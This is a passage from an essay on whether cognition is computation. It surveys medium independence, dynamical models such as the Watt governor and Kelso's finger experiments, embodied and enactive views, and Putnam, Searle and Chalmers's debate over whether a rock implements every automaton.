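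Maley thinks a simpler argument is available, since neural firing depends on changes in voltage in the standard equations. But he argues that anyone who accepts this argument must also accept that a door lock computes. The pins in a cylinder lock respond only to the pattern of heights along the key, whatever its colour or material. The lock follows a rule, and doing so is its function. Torque wrenches and lawn sprinklers would also count as computing.

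Piccinini could avoid this by calling a system medium-independent only if its rules are defined without reference to any material. This works for computers, because engineers start from such a definition. But brains have no such definition, so no brain could qualify.

The lock seems to me a less damaging example than the sprinkler, and a stomach would be more damaging than either. A lock tells right keys from wrong ones and holds the door shut. A program that checks passwords does the first job without any metal, so it isn't absurd to call that job a computation, but no program can hold a door shut. A defender of Piccinini could say that the sprinkler's only job is also one that no program can do, because its function is to wet the lawn. The test would then apply to jobs rather than whole objects, and a brain could have jobs of both kinds.

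Maley prefers to require representation as well. The differential gears in a car let its wheels turn at different speeds on a bend, and the same kind of gears did arithmetic in an old mechanical computer. Maley says that only the computer's gears compute, because only their rotation represents the value of a variable. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) also makes representation necessary. This excludes the lock, but Maley accepts that it also excludes a machine that turns meaningless strings into other meaningless strings, even if it implements a Turing machine. Requiring representation is also risky against Swiatczak, who claims that mental representation requires consciousness. If both requirements hold, mental computation requires consciousness, and computationalists can't use it to explain consciousness without circularity.

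Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, doubts that brains work this way. A digital computer has to keep its voltages separate from everything else going on inside it, which takes resources, such as fans to stop heat from disturbing the circuits. Most of the machine's physical properties go unused. Brains have to be economical with energy, so Chirimuuta expects evolution to have used whatever properties cells happened to have.

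Chirimuuta compares two ways of sending messages using the positions of sheep on a hillside. You could build paths with electric fences, so the sheep can stand only in the right places. This is expensive, but the code would work just as well with goats. Or you could let the sheep wander and gradually work out a code that fits how they move. This is cheaper and carries more information, but the code now depends on the weather, the slope and how hungry the sheep are, and wouldn't work with goats. She thinks the brain's signals are like the wandering sheep.

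This argument concerns what evolution is likely to have done, and saving energy is not all that matters. Signals also have to survive noise, and a signal that travels far may need some kind of shielding. But Chirimuuta identifies the right question. Piccinini argues that the chemical signals in brains don't refute computationalism, because computers also have processes that are not part of their computation, such as temperature regulation. For the objection to work, a critic would have to show that the chemical processes are not computational and that they occur at the level where the brain is supposed to compute. If Chirimuuta is right, no clear line separates the brain's signals from the processes that merely support them.

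Researchers could look for that line by changing the temperature of some tissue, or the chemical that carries a signal, while keeping the frequency and timing of the spikes the same. If the neurons receiving the signal responded as before, that would be evidence for medium-independence. If such changes usually affected what people perceived or decided, that would be strong evidence against the narrow claim. This repair therefore leaves computationalism open to refutation, as Piccinini wants. In *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, he calls it a mistake to think that the theory could be justified a priori, that is, without evidence from the brain. The argument from prediction comes close to making that mistake.

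Piccinini also has a more modest answer to objections like Swiatczak's. Computationalists can say that computation is a necessary and important part of the explanation of most thinking and behaviour, and leave room for a separate account of what makes some states conscious. He admits that computationalism would no longer be very interesting if computation turned out to explain only a little. His answer fits the evidence better than Davenport's hypothesis does, because researchers have detailed computational models of perception but, as Davenport says, not much idea of how to implement consciousness.

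### Transparent computationalism

Davenport's phrase "computation, properly understood" suggests another possible reply, that nobody properly understands computation yet. Ron Chrisley distinguishes two readings of "cognition is computation" in *Transparent Computationalism*. On the opaque reading, computation is whatever our current theory describes, and that theory is the best way to understand cognition. On the transparent reading, the best account of cognition will come from whichever theory of computation turns out to be best.

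In 1700, chemists generally thought that water was an element. A claim made then that tears are mostly water was false if "water" meant that element, but true if it meant the stuff in rivers, whatever that turned out to be. The discovery that water is a compound didn't affect the claim in the second sense. Similarly, a transparent computationalist can agree that brains are nothing like Turing machines and wait for a better theory of computation.

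Chrisley defends the distinction against the charge that it changes the subject. I think he has a good case, because people were computing long before Turing proposed his theory, which was an attempt to describe something that already existed. But the transparent reading helps Davenport less than it might seem to, because if we have to wait for the right theory of computation, we can't already know that computation covers every physical process.

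Critics also call the transparent reading circular. Whether it is depends on what the future theory has to explain. If the theory starts from clear cases of computation, such as calculators, laptops and clerks doing sums, it could turn out that brains don't belong with them, and computationalism would be false. The transparent reading is then testable, though only once we have the theory. If the theory has to count brains among its cases, computationalism can't turn out to be false.

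This is a real risk. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), David Wolpert and Jan Korbel survey a wide range of physical systems and propose a broad framework for deciding what each one computes. They include the human brain among the natural systems "that we understand to be computers", although they say it is not clear in advance which computation it performs. Such a framework could tell us a lot about what the brain computes, but it couldn't be independent evidence that the brain computes at all.

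## The view that thinking is a dynamical process and not a computation

The philosopher Tim van Gelder had already tried to answer Davenport's suggestion that computation may be the only possible form of explanation. His 1995 paper "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" argued that many people accepted computationalism because they couldn't imagine an alternative. He based his alternative on the centrifugal governor, a device that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s.

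### The Watt governor

An engine that drives the machines in a cotton mill should turn at a steady speed, even though the boiler pressure varies and workers keep connecting and disconnecting machines. A valve controls how much steam reaches the engine. A programmer might solve the problem with a routine that runs over and over:

1. Measure the engine's speed.
2. Compare it with the target, and go back to step 1 if they match.
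3. Measure the steam pressure.
4. Calculate how much the pressure needs to change.
5. Calculate how far to move the valve.
6. Move the valve and go back to step 1.

This routine needs symbols for speed and pressure, and rules that operate on them in a fixed order, but Watt's governor has neither. In the governor, the engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

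If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, its acceleration is

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them down, and the third damps their swinging. The arms settle when the first two terms cancel out, which happens when cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). For arms 40 cm long:

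| Spindle speed | Angle at which the arms settle |
|---|---|
| 60 turns a minute | 51.6° |
| 65 turns a minute | 58.1° |
| 70 turns a minute | 62.9° |

A second equation describes how the engine's speed changes with the setting of the valve, which depends on the angle θ. So the speed and the angle affect each other at the same time. Van Gelder said that any division of this continuous process into separate operations would be arbitrary and pointless.

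A dynamical system is a set of quantities, such as the engine's speed and the angle of the governor's arms, that change together over time according to a rule. If the governor works well, the speed and angle return to the same values after any small disturbance. Mathematicians call this steady state an attractor. Van Gelder proposed that thinking is more like the governor than like a computational routine.

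### Whether the arms represent the speed

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The two are correlated, but correlation is not enough for representation, and even the correlation fails while the speed is changing. If the engine suddenly speeds up from 65 to 70 turns a minute, the arms take a moment to rise from 58.1°. He also thought "standing for" was too simple a relation to describe two things that continually affect each other.

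William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve needs something that carries information about the speed to respond correctly, and Watt put the arms there to carry it. The delay is not a good reason to disagree, since a thermometer just out of the fridge still represents the temperature of the kitchen even though its reading is wrong. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument, concedes that Bechtel may have a point.

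Bechtel's reply makes representation very common and leaves an important difference between the governor and a thinker. The governor's arms respond only to the engine's current speed, so they cannot rise to 62.9° to work out what would happen at 70 turns a minute. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to consider getting wet before it happens.

This difference does not depend on whether a device works continuously. The capacitor in the mountain hut's controller was also a dynamical system, but it represented temperatures that the hut had not yet reached. So the governor is a good example of control without symbols or separate steps, but a continuous device can also contain a model of the world.

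### Fingers and decisions

The governor doesn't think, so van Gelder needed examples from psychology. One was Scott Kelso's research on people who wag their two index fingers in time with a metronome. At slow speeds they can move their fingers symmetrically, both inwards and then both outwards, or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If they start in parallel and the metronome speeds up enough, their fingers suddenly switch to the symmetrical pattern.

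Kelso and his colleagues described this with one quantity, φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0° for the symmetrical pattern and 180° for the parallel one, and it changes according to

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

If the fingers move in parallel except for a small error x, then under the equation x changes at a rate of about (a − 4b)x. When 4b is greater than a, the error shrinks and the pattern is stable. Moving faster reduces b relative to a, and once 4b is less than a, even the smallest error grows until the fingers reach the symmetrical pattern. Errors in that pattern always shrink, which also explains why people who slow down again don't return to the parallel pattern on their own.

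Nothing in Kelso's finger model represents the speed of the fingers or contains an instruction to switch. But how much the model explains is open to question. Zednik (2011) distinguishes dynamical models that describe the parts of a mechanism and what they do from those that provide only a general law, and he puts Kelso's model in the second group. It predicts when the fingers will switch without specifying what the muscles or neurons do. Computational models that only predict behaviour have the same limitation.

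Kelso has since applied the approach to something closer to thought. In *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency* (2016), he argues that a feedback loop leads babies to discover that they can make things happen. A baby's spontaneous movement has an effect on the world, and perceiving the effect makes the baby move more, until its behaviour suddenly changes.

Van Gelder's other example is a theory of decision-making that Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. Fodor had used decisions to argue that thinking must be computation. In Busemeyer and Townsend's theory, the umbrella-taker's attention moves back and forth between the possible outcomes, her preference for each option rises and falls as her attention shifts, and she acts when one preference reaches a threshold. She does not multiply probabilities by values and compare the totals. The theory explains why decisions take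 time and why hurried people choose differently, since a lower threshold gives a faster but less reliable answer. However, it still includes quantities that stand for possible gains and losses, so although it is an alternative to Fodor's sentences and steps, it still treats her as representing the rain.

### Infants who reach for the wrong place

The best-known dynamical model of a cognitive ability concerns a mistake infants make, which Jean Piaget discovered. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and an infant of eight to ten months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy at B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. Piaget thought infants of this age did not yet understand that objects continue to exist independently of the infant's actions.

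Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and colleagues published a different explanation in 2001. Their model has no concept of an object. It consists of a range of directions in which the infant could reach, each with a level of activation that changes continuously. Seeing the toy disappear at B activates that direction, but the activation fades. Each earlier reach to A leaves a trace that makes another reach to A more likely. The following simplified version uses invented numbers, with a pull towards B that halves every second:

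| Delay after hiding | Pull towards B | Pull towards A | Infant reaches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 2 | B |
| 1 second | 5 | 2 | B |
| 2 seconds | 2.5 | 2 | B |
| 3 seconds | 1.25 | 2 | A |

In the full model, activation in older infants is strong enough to sustain itself after the toy has disappeared, so they can wait longer without making the mistake. This fits data Adele Diamond published in 1985, in which the delay needed to produce the mistake rose from less than 2 seconds at seven and a half months to more than 10 seconds at twelve months.

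Thelen and Smith also had evidence that Piaget's theory doesn't explain. In experiments published in 1999, they and their colleagues found that infants made the same mistake when there was no hidden toy and the experimenter only drew attention to a lid. Infants who sat for the A trials and stood for the B trials usually reached correctly. Standing up shouldn't affect a belief about where the toy is, but the result makes sense if the trace at A is a memory of a particular movement from a particular posture.

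Yuko Munakata replied in 1998 to earlier work of this kind with a connectionist network that makes the same mistake. Reaching to A strengthens some of its connections, while a memory of B lasts only as long as certain units stay active. Since a connectionist network is a computational model, the behaviour alone does not favour dynamics over computation. John Spencer and Gregor Schöner, who co-developed the 2001 model, argued in 2003 that activation that outlasts its cause can count as a representation. Such activation stands for a place where the infant no longer sees anything, and it can be inaccurate.

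József Topál and colleagues argued in 2008 that infants make the mistake because they treat the hiding as a lesson and learn something like "toys belong at A". Ten-month-olds made the mistake 81% of the time when the experimenter looked at them and talked to them in the usual way, but only 41% of the time when she did not. If Topál's group is right, the mistake involves inference, as computationalists would expect. Spencer, Smith and a colleague showed in 2009 that the dynamical model could produce the same results if it assumed that a friendly experimenter distracts infants from the hiding place. The model was flexible enough to explain Topál's data afterward, but predicting them would have been stronger support.

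### Time and continuity

Van Gelder and Robert Port also made an argument that does not depend on any one model. Thinking happens in real time, but a table such as the parity checker's gives only the order of the steps, not how long they take. A differential equation gives the state of a system at every instant. They concluded that computational models of thinking are always incomplete.

Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, replies that the argument works only if the mind, and not just the brain, is in a new state at every instant. In a fraction of a second, transmitter molecules drift between neurons and muscle fibres contract slightly, but it doesn't follow that the person's thoughts have changed. Even if every mental state is a physical state, as materialists believe, not every physical change has to be a mental one.

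The painted wheel from the parity checker has weight and friction and passes through every angle between Even and Odd. An engineer could write down its equation of motion, just as for the governor, yet the wheel also checks parity. A laptop likewise computes with voltages that rise and fall continuously. Engineers design its circuits to wait until the voltages have settled, so that only "high" and "low" matter.

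*The Proper Treatment of Cognition*, van Gelder's 1992 paper, treats the differences between schools of cognitive science as differences over which kind of dynamical system best models thinking. In 1998 he proposed that the relevant kind is one in which distances between states matter. In the governor, an angle of 62.9° closes the valve a little more than 58.1° does. In the parity checker, Even is not slightly less than Odd, and the wheel can stop a few degrees out of place without affecting the answer. On this proposal, evidence can settle the dispute, because researchers can investigate whether small differences in a brain state have proportionate effects on what people do.

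Computational models can also include timing. Some programs that simulate human thinking assign a duration, such as 50 milliseconds, to each basic step, and so predict how long a task will take. Dynamicists object that these durations are additions to the theory, whereas in Kelso's model the speed of the fingers produces the switch. This gives dynamical models an advantage where timing drives behaviour. Pylyshyn used timing as evidence, but he never thought that a computational theory describes it. Weiskopf traces the disagreement to multiple realisability. If a silicon brain could go through the same steps as a human brain but a thousand times faster, Pylyshyn would say that it had the same thoughts, and dynamicists have reason to doubt this.

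Newer research weakens the link between computation and fixed sequences of steps. Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain*, review evidence that the brain categorises from the start, with predictions constantly shaping how it processes incoming signals. On the traditional view, the brain detects an object's features before it decides what sort of thing the object is. The process they describe resembles the governor more than the routine for the steam engine, yet Barrett and Miller call it a core computational strategy of the brain.

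### Thinking with a body

Anthony Chemero's 2009 book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* combines dynamical models with James Gibson's theory of perception. According to embodied theories, much of what computationalists attribute to the brain depends on the body and its surroundings. Chemero argues that a theory of cognition needs no mental representations, because it can describe an animal and its environment as one dynamical system.

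Catching a ball is a favourite example. Davenport would expect the fielder to have a model that predicts where the ball will land. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed an easier way. If a ball flies without air resistance and the fielder is standing where it will land, the tangent of the angle at which she looks up is gt/(2v) after t seconds, where v is the ball's horizontal speed, so the tangent increases at a steady rate. If the rate rises, the ball will go over her head, and if it falls, the ball will land in front of her. She only has to run so that the rate stays steady. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed people catching balls in 1993 and found that they ran in roughly this way.

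The fielder doesn't need to predict where the ball will land, which counts against Davenport's argument that successful agents must contain models. But she may still be computing. Something in her has to detect whether the rate is changing and adjust her pace accordingly, and a small circuit could do the same. Boris Belousov and colleagues argued in 2016 that Chapman's method is itself the best solution to a problem of control under uncertainty, provided that the fielder has time to watch the ball. When she has too little time, they calculated, she does better to predict where it will land.

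Chemero also had evidence that tools can become part of the system. In 2010, Dobromir Dotov, Chemero and a colleague asked people to play a simple video game with a mouse, and made the mouse malfunction for a few seconds. While the mouse worked, the players' hand movements fluctuated in a pattern typical of systems whose parts are closely integrated. The malfunction weakened this pattern. The result fits Chemero's view, but a computationalist can accept that a mouse becomes part of a system and still claim that the system computes. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that where a mind ends is a separate question from whether it computes.

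### Computing as something people learned to do

Enactive theories, which treat cognition as a form of activity and not as the building of inner models, have a more direct argument against computationalism. Their case in Hutto, Myin and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Basis of Computation*, runs roughly as follows:

1. If thinking is computation, brains must have computed before there were any social practices, because social practices require thinking.
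2. If computation requires representation, computationalists need to explain how brain states got their meanings without those practices, and nobody has managed it.
3. If it does not, the available theories either apply to far too many things or require neurons to respond to something abstract.
4. We do understand one kind of computation, in which people manipulate symbols according to shared rules. Calculators compute because we use them for this.
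5. So computation depends on thinking, and not the other way round.

Practices matter for some questions. A child who writes "12 + 5 = 17" is probably adding twelve and five. In a society that counted in base thirteen, the same marks would mean that fifteen and five make twenty. What the child has calculated depends partly on her community, even if her hand and brain do the same things in both cases.

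The third step includes an objection to Piccinini's claim that brain signals are medium-independent. Hutto and colleagues say that a neuron responds to concrete features of the signals it receives, and that only our description of those signals is independent of the material. This is true, but it is also true of a calculator's circuits. Piccinini needs to claim only that a different material with the same pattern could have played the same part.

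The conclusion doesn't follow from the history of the word "computer" either. Hearts were pumping long before people built pumps and recognized the heart as one. Hutto and colleagues can reply that a calculation, unlike pumping, can give a wrong answer, and that only a practice can set the standard for what counts as wrong. Computationalists who appeal to biological function would say that evolution can set one too. If a brain's estimate of height makes a person's hand miss an object, something has gone wrong whether or not anybody has a rule about it.

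Their own account is that brains are sensitive to which things go together in the world, and that this sensitivity sets off "coordinated cascades" of activity. But this account predicts little. Ernst and Banks's formula predicted how much weight people would give to sight and to touch, and a theory of cascades would have to do the same before it could replace the computational model.

### One simple agent, analysed twice

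Since people's brains are too complicated to settle whether thinking is a dynamical process or a computation, Randall Beer has spent many years studying simulated creatures with a handful of neurons. He evolves their nervous systems rather than designing them. He starts with random ones, keeps those that do best at a task, varies them, and repeats this over many generations.

In a 2015 study by Beer and Paul Williams, two objects fall towards the agent, one after the other. The agent has to catch the second object if it is smaller than the first and avoid it if it is larger. To do this, it must remember the first object's size after that object has gone, which the governor could not do.

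Beer and Williams first described the agent as a dynamical system. Early in the second object's fall, the agent's neural state moves toward the same attractor whatever the objects' sizes. As the object approaches, the attractor splits into two, one leading to catching and the other to avoiding. Which one the agent reaches depends on the state the first object left it in.

Then they used Shannon's information theory to measure how much each neuron's activity revealed about the sizes. Measuring this at every moment let them follow the information about the first object from neuron to neuron and see where the agent kept it until the second one appeared. One neuron's information about which object was larger peaked about when the paths to catching and avoiding were furthest apart.

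The two descriptions complement each other. The dynamical one follows the agent through a single trial and explains how it gets from one state to the next. The informational one has to compare many trials, because a neuron carries information about size only if its activity would have been different had the size been different. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer describes the two theories as different mathematical lenses and thinks it is a mistake to ask which is right. Measuring information does not prove that the agent computes, but an agent that stores a size, compares it with another and acts on the result does much of what computationalists mean by computation.

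An earlier agent that Beer and colleagues described in 2007 makes the two views easier to reconcile. It had three neurons and had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and the experimenters occasionally switched which one did. Beer's group recorded the state of the neurons at the end of every smell and reward, and found that the states fell into separate clusters. Treating each cluster as one state, they could write a table like the parity checker's, in which each smell or reward moves the agent from one state to another. They said that the table only summarised the circuit's normal behaviour, but also that the circuit worked by implementing the table.

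### Another game or another description

That agent makes it hard to maintain that a system cannot be both dynamical and computational. The statistician Cosma Shalizi generalises the point in a January 2026 postscript to *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* (2004). Just as a wave can cross the Atlantic although no water molecule does, symbols and rules can emerge from a continuous process when we describe it in less detail. He calls the supposed opposition between dynamics and computation "deeply misguided", but adds that it would be very hard to find out whether the brain contains the particular symbols that classical computationalists describe. Mitchell also argued, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, that a full account of cognition would need both sets of ideas.

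Beer is also unenthusiastic about a contest between the dynamical and computational views. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* he argues that the idea of a dynamical system alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything, and that dynamical research is too varied to share a single hypothesis. So the claim that the mind is a dynamical system, like Davenport's broadest claim about computation, is too broad to distinguish a mind from a stomach.

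More specific claims can still be tested. Dynamicists would clearly win if they could explain planning, or reasoning about absent things, with a model that has no inner stand-ins for those things and predicts new results better than its rivals. They have not done this yet. McGregor (2025) moves towards it by explaining something close to meaning in terms of the flow of information in an embodied agent, but the account is conceptual and not yet a formal theory. Classical computationalists would win if brain recordings showed states that combine like symbols and keep the same effects when their strength and timing vary, as the wheel's do.

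On present evidence, dynamical models are an alternative to classical computationalism for coordinating movements and steering by sight, and perhaps for some of what infants do. They are less clearly an alternative to computationalism in the broad sense, which counts any process that follows rules independent of its material as a computation. Richard Schmidt and colleagues found in 1990 that two people swinging their legs while watching each other switch patterns at higher speeds, much as the fingers in Kelso's experiments do. The rule for the switch is the same whether nerves or eyesight connect the limbs, so the switch begins to look like a computation in the broad sense. Computationalists who welcome this result have to explain why two pendulum clocks that synchronize on the same wall are not also computing.

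## Whether a physical system computes as a matter of fact

If synchronised clocks might count as computing, it is hard to say which physical systems do not. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, took this worry to its limit by saying that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He reasoned that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as the steps of the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would contain a pattern for every program, including any that computationalists attribute to the brain.

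Philosophers call this a triviality argument, because if almost every object implements almost every computation, we learn nothing about brains from the claim that they compute. Searle wanted to know whether computing is a plain fact about brains, as photosynthesis is about leaves. Hearing that the brain is a digital computer in the same sense as the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas does not answer that question.

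Searle traced the problem to multiple realisability. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but nobody proposes making one out of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer only needs states that someone can label 0 and 1, and Pylyshyn had written that one could be made out of trained pigeons.

### Putnam's rock

Searle did not explain how to find WordStar in the wall, but Hilary Putnam had already published a method. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary object exposed to its surroundings implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton, such as the parity checker, is a machine with a fixed number of states and no scratch tape. By then Putnam had turned against the computational view of mind he had brought into philosophy in the 1960s.

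The proof relies on the claim that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because light and gravity from a changing world keep reaching it. A rock therefore goes through five different physical states in five minutes. Now feed the parity checker nothing but 1s. It starts in Even and switches at every digit, so Putnam's method labels the rock like this:

| Minute | Rock's physical state | Parity checker | Label for the rock's state |
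|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | Even (no digits yet) | "Even" |
| 2 | s2 | Odd (one 1) | "Odd" |
| 3 | s3 | Even (two 1s) | "Even" |
| 4 | s4 | Odd (three 1s) | "Odd" |
| 5 | s5 | Even (four 1s) | "Even" |

"Even" means "s1 or s3 or s5", and "Odd" means "s2 or s4". Whenever the rock leaves Even it enters Odd, and vice versa, so on this labelling it has run the machine. The same method would work for any other object and any other sequence of states.

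Putnam made a weaker claim about machines that receive varying inputs, since a rock cannot answer questions correctly. He argued that any system that matches an automaton's inputs and outputs would implement that automaton, whatever happened inside the system. Functionalism would then reduce to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, did not rely on the objection that "s1 or s3 or s5" is just a list and not a real state, because he doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. A "high" voltage in a transistor also covers a huge number of different arrangements of electrons.

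### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objected instead that Putnam's method relies only on what happened. A system implements a table, he argued, if for every line, being in the first state would reliably cause the system to enter the second. The rock does not meet this condition because its behaviour depends on its surroundings. If the sun had come out in the third minute, the rock would have warmed up and entered a state with no label.

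The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the rest of the table. If the parity checker had received a 0, it would have stayed where it was, but nothing counts as giving this rock a 0. Putnam matched the rock to one run of the machine, which Chalmers calls a trace, but the table describes every run the machine could have had.

Chalmers then found that some very simple systems can meet his own requirement. Consider a traffic light that receives no inputs. It normally goes from green to amber to red and back to green, but if it starts in its fault mode it flashes amber on and off. Suppose that a box contains a clock, which ticks reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it:

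| Dial | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | amber | red | green |
| 2 | amber on | amber off | amber on | amber off |

With these labels, the box satisfies every line of the traffic light's table. If the dial is at 1, each labelled state reliably leads to the correct next state, and if the dial had been at 2, the box would have gone through the fault sequence. Chalmers proved that anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs. He thought most physical objects probably contain both, since marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

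He concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. They can only go through a fixed sequence of states, whereas a person would have acted differently if the day had gone differently.

Requiring a system to respond to inputs rules out the clock, which ticks the same way whatever the input, but it does not rule out a device that remembers its inputs. For example, a box that only stores each digit it receives can be labeled to match a parity checker with its printer disconnected. We label the box "Odd" whenever its record contains an odd number of 1s and "Even" otherwise. If the record is 1101, the label is "Odd". Adding a 0 leaves the label unchanged, and adding a 1 changes it to "Even". Under these labels, the box follows the parity checker's whole table, including the lines for digits it never received, although we do the counting when we assign the labels.

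In a more striking case from Chalmers, one machine outputs 0 for every number, while another works out whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Given a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine implements the second. Putnam's conclusion about behaviourism is then nearly true of simple automata. If minds were such automata, two people who would always behave alike would have the same mind, provided that each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

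### A machine with separate parts

In the simple automata that cause this trouble, a state is just a name, with nothing inside it. Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components. Each component can take a limited number of values, and a rule gives its next value from the present values of all the components and the current input. Other rules give the outputs. A physical system implements such an automaton if three conditions hold:

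1. The system has a separate physical region for each component.
2. The states of each region match the values of its component, and the system's inputs and outputs match those of the automaton.
3. For every possible combination of values and inputs, being in the matching physical state would reliably cause the system to enter the state, and produce the output, that the rules require.

An old two-wheel mileage counter is a simple example. Its components are the tens digit and the units digit. The units digit goes up by one each mile and returns to 0 after 9. The tens digit goes up only when the units digit is 9, so 39 becomes 40.

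A counter with a tens wheel and a units wheel displays the same numbers in the same order as a counter that pulls a strip printed with the numbers 00 to 99 past a small window, so the two implement the same simple automaton with 100 states. If somebody turns the tens wheel from 3 to 7 when the first counter reads 39, it will read 79 and then 80. If somebody paints a 7 over the 3 in 39 on the strip, the second counter will read 79 and then 40, because its two digits don't interact as the wheels do.

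The demand for separate parts makes false implementations very hard to find. Suppose an object has two regions, each with 1,000 possible physical states. Someone who wants to interpret the object as the mileage counter can choose 2,000 labels, one for each state of each region. But the states can combine in a million ways, and every combination has to lead to the right result. As the number of states per region grows, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of labels.

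In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers considered an automaton with 1,000 components that can each take ten values, giving it 10^1000 possible states. He estimated that an arbitrary set of physical states had less than one chance in (10^1000)^(10^1000) of meeting the automaton's state-transition requirements. Searle's claim that his wall runs WordStar is therefore almost certainly false.

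Chalmers acknowledged two flaws in his definition. One is that a system can still satisfy it trivially if every component keeps a complete record of all the others. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times longer than at the start. Such a system would soon be too large to fit in the universe, but Chalmers thought a good definition should exclude it anyway.

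His other worry was that the demand for separate regions may be too strict. A computer often moves a value from one part of its memory to another, so the value has no fixed region. Smolensky's networks raise the same difficulty for thoughts, because a single pattern of activity encodes John, the girl and their roles. The network's units are separate regions, but the parts of the thought are not. Yet without some demand of this kind, anything that implemented the simple automaton would also implement the one with parts. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argues that the account is not general enough and does not block the triviality arguments.

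One object can also implement several of these automata at once. If each is enough for a mind, the object has several minds. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir considers such cases a threat to the sufficiency claim. Chalmers accepts the result and would expect a powerful computer running two suitable programs to have two minds.

### Other ways to exclude the rock

According to *Computation in Context* (2024), few philosophers now accept that computational descriptions are trivial. Most add a further condition on implementation but disagree about which one.

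Davenport also denied that everything implements every computation. He held that a program specifies a causal system, so a rock is not running a program unless its states cause one another as the program requires. This is consistent with his reply to Swiatczak, which requires only that every physical process perform at least one computation. Chalmers agrees that every object performs some computation, because anything implements an automaton with a single state.

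On Piccinini's mechanistic account, rocks and storms don't compute because they have no function. The account also holds that the mechanism determines which physical differences matter. If a circuit responds the same way to 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts, the two voltages count as the same input, whether or not anyone has classified them that way.

Shagrir and Maley require representation for computation. The painted wheel's Odd half can stand for "the lamp is on" if presses of the switch turn the wheel, but s2 does not stand for anything. Defenders of this approach have to explain how a brain state can represent something without a person to interpret it. Similarly, mechanists have to explain how a brain can have functions that nobody gave it.

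### Searle's deeper objection

Searle expected someone to find a definition that would exclude the wall, and suggested it might include the causal relations between a program's states, but he thought no definition would solve the deeper problem. "Syntax is not intrinsic to physics", he argued, because nothing is a symbol unless someone treats it as one. This objection differs from his better-known one about a man following rules in Chinese, which concerns whether symbols can have meaning.

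Searle compared computers to chairs. A rock might have the shape of a chair, but it would not function as a chair until somebody used it as one. Likewise, a pattern in a brain might match the steps of a text editor, but the brain would not be running the editor unless somebody interpreted it that way. We do the interpreting when we use a laptop, and Searle asked who does it in the brain.

Computationalists usually argue that a complicated task breaks down into simpler ones until no intelligence is needed. A computer can multiply six by eight by adding sixes, and add by changing 0s and 1s. Searle replied that someone still has to treat the voltages at the lowest level as 0s and 1s. On his view, a visual system no more computes an object's distance than a nail computes how far to go into a plank.

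The comparison with a chair is doubtful, because some functions need no user. Searle himself thought that hearts pump blood as a matter of fact. The question is whether computing is more like being a chair or like pumping blood, and the mileage counter looks more like the heart. Its tens wheel advances when the units wheel passes 9, whether or not anyone reads the wheels. That causal pattern doesn't depend on our convention of calling the position "9".

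Searle also argued that 0s and 1s cannot explain anything, because only voltages and chemicals have effects. He cited a famous 1959 study of the frog's eye by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, which described the anatomy and physiology of the cells. He said nobody complained that they should have looked for the frog's program.

But the passage he quoted describes a nerve fibre by what it responds to and what it ignores. The fibre ignores changes in general lighting and fires when a sharp edge of any shape moves into its field and stops there. A silicon device could do the same, so even this example is partly about a pattern that does not depend on the material. Searle could accept that and still refuse to call the pattern a computation, but the dispute would then be largely about the meaning of "computation".

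### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind used a similar idea in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) to argue that no computation could be conscious. The paper distinguishes two steps that people often confuse. The first is physical, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts without help. In the second, a conscious agent, whom Lerchner calls a mapmaker, assigns the voltage a symbol from a limited set, and only then does it count as a "1". The abstraction fallacy is the mistake of treating the resulting description as a physical process in the machine.

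Lerchner imagines a device that goes through a sequence of steady voltages. One mapping from voltages to symbols makes the sequence a melody, another makes it the same melody backwards, and a third makes it a list of stock market prices. Nothing about the voltages favours one of these readings. He adds that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that the computational description ignores, because whoever chose the mapping decided to treat both voltages as the same symbol.

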